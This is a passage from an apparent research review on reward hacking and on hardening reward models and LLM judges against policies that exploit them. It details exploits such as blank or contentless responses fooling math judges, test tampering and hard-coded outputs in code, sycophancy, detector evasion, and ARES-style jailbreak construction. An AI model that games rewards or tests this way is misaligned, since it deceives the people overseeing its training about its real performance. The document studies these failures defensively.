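Other groups have applied the same loop to other kinds of scorer. Juneja and colleagues used it for step-level verifiers, as the last section described. *RubricArmor* (2026) applies it to rubrics, the lists of criteria that a judge checks a response against. Its attacker writes responses that satisfy the current rubric without doing the task, and a repair step then revises the rubric until those responses score lower. *ARES* (2026) looks for failures of the policy and the reward model together.

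### Do word substitutions fool reward models?

Synonym swaps succeeded 18.8% of the time on the standard criterion and never on the strict one. But when Tamber and colleagues used a masked language model to replace words, the attack fooled an undefended reward model 99.3% of the time. Taken at face value, the two studies disagree about whether reward models resist word substitutions.

Most of the gap is probably due to how many versions each attack tried. Bukharin and colleagues generated 50 edited versions of each response, according to their paper's main text, or 100, according to its appendix, and kept the one whose score rose most. Tamber and colleagues' search could try about 131,000 versions (256 at each of 512 steps), more than a thousand times as many. It needed 49 steps on average, or roughly 12,000 versions. Limited to 50 or 100 versions, it would have stopped partway through the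 first step.

The criteria also define success differently. Tamber and colleagues had no gold reward, so they counted an attack as successful if it lifted a rejected response above the chosen one, even if some of the edits improved the text. Bukharin and colleagues compared the edited text with a response from the starting model and required the edited text to get the lower gold reward. Synonym swaps are designed to preserve meaning, so they seldom make a response much worse and could hardly ever push the gold reward 1.96 standard deviations below average. The zero on the strict criterion therefore almost follows from the design of the attack and is not evidence that the reward model is robust.

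Tamber and colleagues set the harder test in one respect, because their edits had to close a real gap in score. In the other study, any increase in score could be enough, provided quality also fell.

The standard criterion is also rather unstable for the public reward models, where judges replaced the gold reward. On the 27-billion-parameter model, synonym swaps succeeded 20% of the time according to human raters, 56% according to one judge and 2% according to another. Synonym swaps produce only small differences in quality, which are hard to judge.

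So the results don't conflict. Word substitutions easily fool reward models if the attacker can search for long enough, but a short search mostly finds harmless edits. The longer search seems closer to what a policy does in training, since a policy makes many attempts. The quality check is also worth keeping, because a score that rises along with quality is not a failure. A test that combined a long search with a quality check would be more informative than either study.

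### An auditor inside the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained attacker but froze the reward model instead of trying to repair it. They trained a separate detector, the auditor, which reads the reward model's internal activations just before the final score. The auditor outputs A, its estimate of the probability that a response is genuinely good and not an exploit.

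The attacker earns

R(x, y) + 0.5 · log A

minus a KL penalty. A response that the auditor rates at 0.89 loses 0.06 points, and one rated at 0.21 loses 0.78. The attacker therefore looks for responses that score well and also look genuine.

The auditor needs labeled examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are preferred responses from the original comparisons that also pass a check specific to the task. The exploits are harder to label, because some of the attacker's high-scoring responses really are good. Beigi and colleagues rank them by

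(1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the attacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C is the cosine of the angle between two steps in the reward model's activation space, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the attacker's. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the attacker's 3.5, then G is 1.5. With C = 0.9, the result is only 0.15, since the attacker's response seems to be better in the usual way. With C = 0.2, the result is 1.2, and the response becomes an example of an exploit.

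The two models then improve against each other. The auditor updates only when the attacker is getting past it, and it keeps up to 1,000 earlier exploits that it missed, so that it can still detect them as it learns to detect new ones.

In the second stage, a fresh policy trains on the gated reward

R(x, y) · A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3 depending on the task. At γ = 2, a response rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula assumes positive scores. If a bad response scores −2, multiplying by 0.04 raises its reward to −0.08, so the gate helps it. The pairwise loss leaves the zero point of a reward model arbitrary, and anyone who reuses the method has to choose it with care.

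#### Separating the data from the gate

Beigi and colleagues compared the gate with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on data from their own attacker. One task measured sycophancy, meaning here the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. Another measured gaming in code, such as hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with tests. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy. All figures are percentages except helpfulness, which is a score.

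| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retraining on the attacker's data | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor's gate | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining on the attacker's data accounted for about four fifths of the gate's total reduction in sycophancy and just under two thirds of its reduction in code gaming. The choice of attacker made a smaller difference, of 4 to 5 points in each case. Beigi and colleagues think Adv-RM does worse because two reward models trained on the same data share its biases, so they agree about the ordinary-looking exploits that matter here. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

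The gate also barely reduces helpfulness, whereas both forms of retraining lowered it by 6 to 9 points. A KL penalty alone lowered helpfulness by 9 points and still left sycophancy at 53.8%.

The auditor depends heavily on the quality of its training examples. When random negatives replaced the attacker's exploits, sycophancy rose to 49.2% and code gaming to 39.6%, slightly worse than Adv-RM. When the auditor was trained on all of the attacker's outputs without filtering, the figures were 40.3% and 27.9%. Most of the gate's value therefore depends on having an attacker to train it.

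#### A frozen auditor is still a fixed target

Beigi and colleagues say the gate beats retraining because a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, while the auditor responds continuously during training. But they freeze the auditor during policy training, so the product of the frozen reward model and the frozen auditor is also a fixed scoring function, which the policy can search for errors.

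A more likely explanation is that the auditor trained against an attacker that kept adapting to it, while the retrained reward model learned from the attacker's data and never faced a new attack. Nasr and colleagues' point about optimizing attacks inside the training loop applies here too. The comparison would be fairer if the retrained reward model had gone through the same repeated rounds of attack and training.

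Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the auditor is safe because it has already faced an attacker trained to evade it, and ordinary policy training exerts milder pressure. That is plausible, since the policy gets no explicit bonus for evasion, but it loses reward whenever the auditor flags it, which creates much the same incentive. The policy's KL penalty was also half as strong as the attacker's (0.05 against 0.1), so in that respect it was freer to move away from its reference model.

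*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a detector's accuracy before policy training is a poor predictor of whether it will remain effective during training. Some of the paper's detectors read the policy's own activations, which training can change directly. The auditor reads a frozen reward model, so a policy can evade the auditor only by writing different text.

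The auditor is fairly accurate. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, was 0.79 to 0.84 on the three tasks, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also reports false-positive and false-negative rates of about 4% to 9%, but a detector with those rates would have an AUC of at least 0.85. The error rates must therefore have been measured on a different, easier set of responses.

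### Transfer between kinds of reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues also tested each auditor on tasks it had not trained on. The third task was length bias, where a policy writes ever longer summaries because the reward model scores them higher. Detection transferred well between sycophancy and length bias, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC between code gaming and either other task was 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance.

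The gated policies followed the same pattern. Judging by the baselines, these runs used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. An auditor trained on length bias reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained on sycophancy reduced the average length from 347 to 178 tokens. An auditor trained on all three tasks reached 39.2% and 165 tokens, so each of the other two achieved more than 90% of its improvement on a task they weren't trained on. For code gaming, the auditor trained on sycophancy lowered the rate from 61.3% to 48.2%, about a third of the joint auditor's reduction.

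Beigi and colleagues call this last result weaker but still meaningful. I would rate it lower if the comparison with a KL penalty holds. In the main experiments on Llama 2, a KL penalty without an auditor reduced code gaming to 47.9%.

An auditor that can barely distinguish a code exploit from an honest solution may only be shrinking the reward overall, which also keeps a policy close to where it started. The comparison with a KL penalty alone supports the other two results, because that penalty left sycophancy at 57.6% and length at 271 tokens.

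The attacks themselves spread more easily than the defense. An attacker trained only on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and one trained on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A habit of exploiting one task can evidently carry over to another even when the two exploits look different to the reward model. (Some of the rise in sycophancy might also come from general damage, since a model that has lost some of its competence may give up correct answers more readily.)

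Beigi and colleagues attribute the pattern of detection to the reward model's representations, in which code gaming forms a separate cluster. Their experiment can't separate the kind of exploit from the kind of text, because code gaming differs from the other two tasks in both. *hacktrace* (2026) holds the kind of text constant, since all of its exploits occur in code. Its detector had an AUC of 0.968 on test tampering, which fell to 0.764 when the training data left out that family and kept the others. Every case of tampering edits the test file, while only 0.3% of hard-coded solutions do. Training on other code exploits therefore didn't prevent the drop, and what an exploit does seems to matter as well as the kind of text.

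None of these studies trained an auditor on jailbreaks. If the same pattern holds, such an auditor would help against reward hacks that the reward model represents similarly to jailbreaks, but would do little against the rest. Flattery and persuasive framing are more likely to overlap with jailbreaks than tampering with tests, which probably has little in common with them.

### Pessimistic reward models

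All the methods so far collect examples of failure, so they depend on those examples resembling what a policy will do. Pessimistic reward models avoid this dependence by giving low scores to responses for which there is little evidence.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tuned a reward model to minimize

E[ R(x, y*) − R(x, y₀) ] + w · (pairwise loss)

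where y* is the response that the current reward model likes best out of 64 samples, y₀ is a response from a reference model, and w is a weight. The first term lowers the score of whatever is currently winning. The second stops the reward model from contradicting its human comparisons, so a response keeps a high score only if the data support it. This is still adversarial training, with best-of-64 sampling as the attacker, but it stores no attack examples and never has to decide whether a winning response is bad.

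The experiments used 1-billion-parameter models that summarize online posts, and a judge compared their summaries with human ones. A policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 7.2% of comparisons without a KL penalty and 40.2% with one. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward model won 40.8% without the penalty. Pessimism therefore hardly improved on the best conventional result, but it made the penalty unnecessary.

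More strikingly, the reward model was hardened against a weak attacker but held up under far stronger optimization, which has seldom been true of jailbreak defenses. Best-of-64 sampling has a divergence of about 3.2 by the usual formula, while the policy trained without a penalty reached 114. However, this result comes from one narrow task with small models, and there may be fewer ways to cheat in summaries than in open-ended conversation.

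Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, corrected a reward model's scores without changing the model. They trained a small network to predict the model's internal features on ordinary responses, then subtracted the network's prediction error from the score. The error tends to be large for unusual responses, so they lose points. On grade-school mathematics problems with 512 samples per question, accuracy was 81.1% with the correction and 71.5% without it.

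Much of that gain comes from choosing typical answers. When Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and picked the response with the smallest prediction error, accuracy was 80.3%. On harder reasoning problems that the small network had not trained on, the same method scored 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for the reward model alone. The reward model made selection worse, and the correction worked mainly by outweighing its scores.

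Pessimism also penalizes unusually good responses, because it treats all unusual responses alike. Examples from a trained attacker can in principle teach the reward model which unusual responses are bad. A developer deciding whether to borrow jailbreak data can still use these results as a baseline that the data should beat, because pessimism needs no attack examples.

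## Hardened language-model judges under reinforcement learning

Developers often test a judge the way they test a chat model against jailbreaks, by running a fixed list of attacks and counting how many succeed. A judge that does well on this test may still fail as a reward, because a policy in training isn't limited to the listed attacks. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) sorts 45 studies by the judge's role, such as target of an attack or tool for carrying one out, but has no separate category for a policy that trains against the judge. The most direct evidence of how judges perform as rewards comes from those that grade mathematics, where an answer key shows when the judge is wrong.

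### A failure that surfaced in training

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a training run that collapsed. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared each response with a reference answer and output yes or no. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy's KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only generic phrases for introducing a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

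Zhao and colleagues then tried ten responses of this sort on other judges. Four were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were opening phrases or words in several languages. The table shows the percentage of the time a judge wrongly accepted one of these responses (the false-positive rate) over five sets of questions. The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

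| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned for grading | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

A larger judge wasn't safer, at least among the Qwen models. Having the judge reason step by step and vote over five attempts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked better for mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 78.7% to 2.8%. On open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

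Their repaired judge, Master-RM, was fine-tuned with a simple form of adversarial training. They started with 160,000 graded responses and sampled 20,000 of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each question. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restates the task, and labeled it as an incorrect answer. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data. The fine-tuned judge still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for both, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

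The added examples account for only part of the improvement. The judge in the second-to-last row, which other researchers had fine-tuned from the same base model on the original 160,000 examples alone, already averaged 1.1%. The added examples mainly removed the worst remaining cases.

Newer judges vary in how easily they are fooled. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model accepted one contentless response on 84.7% of problems. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model accepted each of the paper's 14 test responses on at most 1.5% of problems.

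### Candidates from the judge's own output

A list of ten responses can't cover much, so Li and colleagues automated the search. For each of 50 questions, their method (AdvJudge-Zero) gives a judge the question and a cue that a solution follows. It takes the 300 tokens the judge would most likely write next, extends them one token at a time, and narrows them to five strings by the seventh token. It then puts each candidate where the response should go and keeps those that change the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes".

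They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string in the pool that fooled the judge. The ten responses from Zhao and colleagues averaged 54% to 72% by the same measure. Most of that gap may come from the size of the pools, and the search seems to find more flaws rather than worse ones. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on MATH, the full pool of 936 strings reached 99.9% and the ten responses from Zhao and colleagues reached 68.0%, but the ten discovered strings that worked on the most questions reached only 61.5%.

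In these tests the string replaces the whole response. Li and colleagues also appended the strings to an ordinary wrong answer, which they consider more realistic. The appended strings fooled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on 23% of questions, down from 100%. They fooled Omni-Judge, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter grader, on 58%, and Master-RM on none. The same kind of string had fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions when it replaced the response.

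Appending to a solution is a more realistic attack than replacing it only if the policy keeps writing solutions. The policy stopped writing them in the first collapsed run and in the training runs described below, so replacement is a real threat to a judge used as a reward.

### Why variety mattered more than quantity

To harden a judge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 10,000 graded examples. Half were correct answers with informal lead-ins, and the rest were wrong, including bare exploits, exploits inside a mathematical sentence, and ordinary wrong answers. They tested the hardened judge on exploits discovered with other model families.

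For the Qwen3 judge, the false-positive rate on these held-out exploits fell from 98.33% to 0.42%, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. The low figure depends partly on the test pool. Rerunning the search on two other models with a new random seed produced 3,954 new strings, and at least one of them fooled the hardened judge on 10.25% of questions. Some increase was to be expected, because this pool was several times larger and one successful string was enough for a question to count. Strings drawn from the hardened judge's own output failed in all 807 attempts.

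Omni-Judge was harder to fix. The table shows its false-positive rate on held-out exploits, in percent. Each fine-tuned version was trained on 10,000 examples, and the versions differed only in which exploits those examples included.

| Exploits in the training data | Held-out false positives |
|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 30.4 |
| 265, each equally likely | 32.3 |
| 265, each kind equally likely | 10.0 |
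| 10, spread over nine kinds | 4.0 |
| 20, spread over nine kinds | 12.5 |
| 50, mostly of two kinds | 99.9 |
| The 10 that fooled the judge most often | 98.2 |

Two of the nine kinds supplied 230 of the 265 exploits in the pool, and several kinds supplied only two each. A kind with two exploits makes up less than 1% of the exploit examples if every exploit is sampled with equal probability, but 11% if every kind is. On one set of questions, 99% of the first hardened version's failures came from strings that imitate the heading before the reference answer, a kind that was almost absent from its training pool.

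This resembles the results for jailbreak defenses, where safety classifiers improved as their training data covered more kinds of disguise. It is harder to reconcile with the finding by Hu and colleagues that chat models learn most from the most effective attacks. The ten most effective exploits were probably near-duplicates, so the judge learned about as much from all ten as it would have from one.

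Still, I wouldn't rely too heavily on these numbers. Each row comes from a single fine-tuning run, and poor coverage alone doesn't explain why two of the recipes made the judge far worse than no training at all. Half the examples teach the judge to accept short, informal text, so a judge that learned to recognize only a narrow set of exploits may have started accepting everything else. The recipe also made no difference for the Qwen judges. On the 30-billion-parameter one, the balanced version scored 0.58% and the simple version 0.42%.

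### Training against the hardened judge

Li and colleagues then used the Qwen3 judge to reward a half-billion-parameter policy. The hardened judge was the simple version, so these runs test hardening in general, not the value of variety. Each condition had ten runs on MATH and ten on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. During each 500-step run, the judge scored 8,000 responses. They called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses.

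| | MATH, undefended | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, undefended | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct responses | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The means overstate the typical effect because a few runs had very many false positives, including one GSM8K run with 5,629. The paper therefore compares the runs by rank, which gives one-sided p-values of 0.0002 for MATH and 0.0006 for GSM8K. This is good evidence that hardening reduced false positives.

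The evidence that it prevents collapse is weaker. Fisher's exact test on the collapse counts gives a one-sided p of about 0.016 for MATH and 0.105 for GSM8K, where p is the probability that chance alone would split the collapsed runs at least this unevenly. The GSM8K result also depends on the threshold for counting a run as collapsed, since two of the three collapsed runs had only 236 and 275 false positives, about 3% of their responses.

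The most common exploit, an empty response, wasn't in the hardening data. Empty responses accounted for 11,594 false positives across the 20 undefended runs, or 88% of the total, but only 74 in the hardened runs. One hardened GSM8K run suggests that the judge rejected empty responses, and that the count didn't fall just because the policy never started writing them. The policy's last 480 responses in that run averaged about zero words, and the judge accepted only 68 wrong responses in the whole run, so it must have rejected most of the empty ones.

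Here, protection against one kind of exploit extended to another. The generalization is fairly small, because all the training exploits were short strings with no answer in them, and an empty response is the extreme case. The same run also shows that training can go wrong even with a robust judge. Two of the ten hardened MATH runs likewise ended with very short responses.

A larger policy exploited the undefended judge less. In three MATH runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong responses, so none of the runs counts as collapsed.

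### A low score on the fixed attacks, and five collapses

Li and colleagues also trained the policy with General-Verifier as the reward. General-Verifier was the most robust judge against their fixed attacks, with false-positive rates of 0.00%, 0.00%, 0.01% and 3.77% on the four question sets, but all five training runs collapsed. About half of the 8,000 responses in each run were false positives, compared with about 0.5% for the hardened Qwen3 judge on MATH.

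The policy exploited General-Verifier in a different way, which required no special string. The verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When a response was cut off or contained no answer, the verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved the response.

Omni-Judge's fixed-attack scores were misleading in the opposite direction. The attacks fooled it on nearly every mathematics question, yet training against the undefended version didn't collapse. Omni-Judge was vulnerable to strings that imitate chat formatting, which this policy never wrote, and it correctly rejected the empty and garbled responses that the policy did write. Anyone choosing between these two judges by their fixed-attack scores would have picked the wrong one.

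The scores for General-Verifier are themselves in dispute. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank response on 66.8% of MATH questions and an opening phrase on 87.0% of questions from a harder competition. Li and colleagues ran the same ten responses on those two sets and report 0.00%. One possible explanation is that their fixed tests read only the first few tokens of a judge's reply, which works for judges that answer yes or no at once but would miss a verdict that comes after a page of reasoning. (They did check that the first token settles the verdict, but on general-purpose models.)

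If that explanation is right, the verifier was never robust, and scoring a blank response the same way as in training would have exposed the flaw. The benchmark still failed, because its reassuring score was almost unrelated to how the verifier behaved as a reward.

### Which flaw a policy finds

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported a similar, earlier case in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to grade mathematics more accurately. On the difficult cases that a rule-based checker had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. A 7-billion-parameter policy then hacked the fine-tuned verifier during training but not the original. The original also failed many fixed probes, so neither its accuracy nor its probe results would have predicted that it was the safer reward.

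Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation. A policy can learn an exploit only if it happens to write it and the judge then accepts it, so what matters is the product

exposure = N · p · FPR

where N is the number of responses per training step, p the share of the starting policy's responses that use the exploit, and FPR the judge's false-positive rate on it. In one of their runs, the judge accepted an unsupported claim of correctness 90% of the time and a claim of authority 61% of the time. The policy wrote the first in 0.6% of its responses and the second in 2.1%. With 256 responses per step, the exposures are about 1.4 and 3.3, and the policy exploited the claim of authority first.

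They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. The policy almost never wrote exploits unprompted (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they mixed 14 kinds into its fine-tuning data at different rates. At least one kind became common in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind to become common had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6.

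False-positive rates still separated exploited from unexploited patterns well, with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. But this result is close to the best case for a fixed test, because the researchers had taught the policy the same exploits that were on the list. A judge's ordinary accuracy did not help separate the patterns, with an AUC of 0.379.

Blocking a single exploit achieved little. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the exploit that had become dominant the first time. In each repeat, a different exploit became dominant, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

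The formula also helps explain the General-Verifier runs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of a weak policy's responses are cut off and the verifier accepts 30% of those. With 16 responses per step, as in those runs, the policy receives about one undeserved reward per step. A string that always fools the verifier but appears once in a million responses would earn one reward per 62,500 steps. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit took hold after a few hundred rewards.

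Besides exposure, problem difficulty matters, because the same exploit is reinforced more strongly on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each response with others to the same problem, so an accepted exploit gets a larger relative reward when the honest attempts fail. The policy adopted exploits only on problems it rarely solved. The training method matters too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a policy quickly hacked a 1.5-billion-parameter judge in ordinary training, while either a KL penalty or a penalty on large gradients largely prevented it. Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their runs may be more prone to hacking than many real ones.

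### When the exploit is an ordinary wrong answer

All of these judges had a reference answer to compare against. When a judge has none, a policy can more easily fool it without odd strings. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on GSM8K against judges that saw only the problem and the proposed solution. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong solutions that the judge accepted were fluent, and one was correct in every step except the last sum.

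Ordinary accuracy did matter here. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, the better a judge could tell right from wrong solutions before training, the less the policy fooled it (a rank correlation of −0.69). This probably doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues. Their judges had reference answers and almost never misjudged a normal attempt, so the only errors left to exploit were on strange inputs. When a judge has no reference answer and must assess the work itself, a policy can exploit its everyday mistakes. Most reward models are in that position, and hardening them against strange strings would leave those mistakes in place.

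Wang also tried to use measurements taken before training to predict the outcome for three new judges, but the test was inconclusive. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ranged from moderately to very badly fooled.

### Reading a jailbreak-style benchmark of reward models

A benchmark built like a jailbreak test measures the share of listed attacks that fool a reward model. A high share reveals real flaws, though a given policy may never reach them. A low share is evidence of robustness only to the kinds of attack on the list, and only if the score is read exactly the same way in the test as in training. Adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't broaden the coverage or correct a difference in how the score is read.

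A reward model could improve greatly on jailbreak prompts that a policy would almost never write as responses (exposure close to zero) without becoming a better training signal. Blank, truncated and confidently wrong responses are probably more relevant tests.

Weighting each failure by how often the policy produces it would make the score more useful, and estimating those frequencies takes fairly few samples. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 per set of problems, about 5% of the responses in one training run. But samples from the starting policy miss exploits that are rare at first, and the frequencies change during training. In six of their runs, a second exploit took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second exploit more often than the first. A bad benchmark score can therefore be good reason to reject a reward model, but a good score is not enough to trust one without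 a training run checked against a gold reward.

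## Whether a hardened reward model makes the policy harder to jailbreak

Whether a hardened reward model makes the policy harder to jailbreak depends on how the reward model's errors affect the policy's training. Suppose a policy in training responds to a harmful request with three refusals and one harmful answer. Many current training algorithms compare each response's score with the group's average. If the reward model gives each refusal 10 points and the harmful answer 18, the average is 12, and training makes the harmful answer more likely. If a hardened reward model gives the harmful answer only 2 points, the average is 8, and training makes the refusals more likely.

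Repairing the reward model helps much less if all four responses comply, because training can then only favor one harmful answer over another. The policy therefore has to refuse at least occasionally before a better reward model can make it refuse more often.

### Repairing a reward model with jailbreak-style requests

*ARES* comes closest to testing this directly. It starts from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy that the researchers had trained for helpfulness with reinforcement learning, and a public 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. An attacker model that doesn't refuse harmful requests builds each attack from four parts: a harmful topic, a persona for the user, a goal (such as a kind of document to write) and a persuasive tactic. It also writes a harmful and a safe response to each attack, and the researchers can use the pair to test and train the reward model.

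The search picks parts uniformly for 500 rounds. After that, each successful attack raises the weight of the parts it used, by at most 40% at a time, and of the categories they belong to. A judge grades the policy's own response, and the reward model scores the two prewritten ones. This gives three types of failure:

- Reward model only: the reward model scores harmful text highly, but the policy doesn't write such text.
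- Policy only: the policy writes a harmful response, and the reward model gives it a low score.
- Both: the policy writes a harmful response and the reward model approves of it, so nothing in training would correct the policy.

The researchers first repair the reward model using the failures that involve it, general helpfulness data, and examples that discourage needless refusals. They then train the policy on the requests where it failed, using the repaired reward model to provide the reward.

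The table combines results from several of the paper's experiments. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are public sets of harmful requests (StrongREJECT is also the name of the judge discussed earlier). Their columns give the share of responses that a judge graded as completely safe. The last column gives the share of harmless but risky-looking questions that the policy refused.

| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Harmless refused |
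|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 model | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Helpfulness training (starting point) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Policy repaired, 3,000 attacks | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Both repaired, generic safety data | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Both repaired, attacks sampled uniformly | 0.88 | 0.91 | not given |
| Both repaired, 2,000 attacks | 0.91 | not given | not given |
| Both repaired, 4,000 attacks | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

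Repairing both the reward model and the policy raised safety from 0.75 to 0.95 on HarmBench and from 0.79 to 0.97 on StrongREJECT. Repairing only the policy, while still training it on the original reward model, achieved 55% of the HarmBench gain and 83% of the StrongREJECT gain. In this experiment, training on the unrepaired reward model mostly reinforced safe behavior, contrary to the paper's argument that it would keep reinforcing unsafe behavior. This is probably because the original reward model already ranked 93.2% of the safety comparisons correctly on RewardBench, a public test set.

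### How much of the gain comes from the reward model

The remaining gap between full repair and policy-only repair is 0.09 on HarmBench and 0.03 on StrongREJECT. With 300 test requests, the standard error of either gap would be about 0.02, so only the HarmBench gap would be clearly different from zero. That standard error reflects only the choice of requests. The paper gives one figure per condition and doesn't report variation between training runs.

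The full repair also appears to have used more data than the policy-only repair, with 4,000 successful attacks compared to 3,000. The reported generation times, 9 and 6.75 hours, have the same ratio. But full repair with only 2,000 attacks reached 0.91 on HarmBench, above the 0.86 for policy-only repair with 3,000, so the extra data probably doesn't explain the gap.

The number of attacks each policy trained on is less clear. The 4,000 include failures of the reward model alone, which never reach the policy's training set, and *ARES* doesn't report how many there were. The policy in the full repair may therefore have trained on fewer harmful requests than the policy in the other condition, which would strengthen the case for repairing the reward model.

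The choice of attacks mattered about as much as the repair of the reward model. When the researchers repaired both models but sampled the attacks uniformly, the policy scored 0.88 on HarmBench, slightly better than with policy-only repair, and 0.91 on StrongREJECT, slightly worse. A developer who can make only one of these improvements might do equally well with a better search for attacks.

In the paper, the discovery rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that exposed a failure, fell from 63.5% to 4.3% when the researchers reran the search on the repaired system. This rate seems to count failures of either model, so part of the drop may come from the reward model rather than the policy that users would face. The second search also used the same kinds of topic, persona, goal and tactic as the attacks used for the repair, so it is weak evidence of resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks.

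*ARES* doesn't cover token suffixes, and its attacks are single-turn. HarmBench and StrongREJECT come from outside the training data, but the judge's definition of safety is strict and favors outright refusal. When the researchers left out the data meant to prevent needless refusals, StrongREJECT safety rose to 0.99 and wrongful refusals nearly doubled, to 0.19. Some of the safety gain can therefore come from refusing more often, though the two repair conditions differ by only 0.01 in wrongful refusals, which is too little to explain the gap in safety between them.

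Three human annotators checked the judge on 100 responses. They agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. But those responses came from the discovery phase, before the repaired reward model had shaped the policy's answers.

### What the repaired reward model learned

The reward model's own scores are relevant to data transfer. Its accuracy on one RewardBench subset of requests that a model should refuse rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, and its average on safety comparisons rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. Its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 84.0% to 83.6%.

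Jailbreak-style data made the reward model better at ranking refusals above harmful answers. Nothing suggests that it also made the model harder to fool with padding, flattery or a confident wrong answer, which is the kind of transfer that would help against reward hacking. Performance on difficult chat dropped by a negligible amount.

The RewardBench results can't rule out reward hacking, although the researchers present them that way, because accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons isn't enough, as the mathematics judges showed. The policy also trained for only one or two passes over the data (the paper gives both figures). Its win rate on a test of general instructions barely changed, from 52.0% to 51.8%, so there is no sign of hacking at that point, but it could still appear with longer optimization.

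### Selecting responses with a hardened reward model

The reward model in *ARES* was trained on harmful requests, so an effect on jailbreaks is unsurprising. A stricter test would harden a reward model on ordinary data and check whether the policy still becomes harder to jailbreak. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) came close to this test with a method called Crome.

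Crome adds two kinds of comparison to a general preference dataset. For the first, a language model rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second, the researchers attach two responses to an unrelated question. Both are now equally useless, so the reward model should score them equally. The loss for such a tie is

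−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

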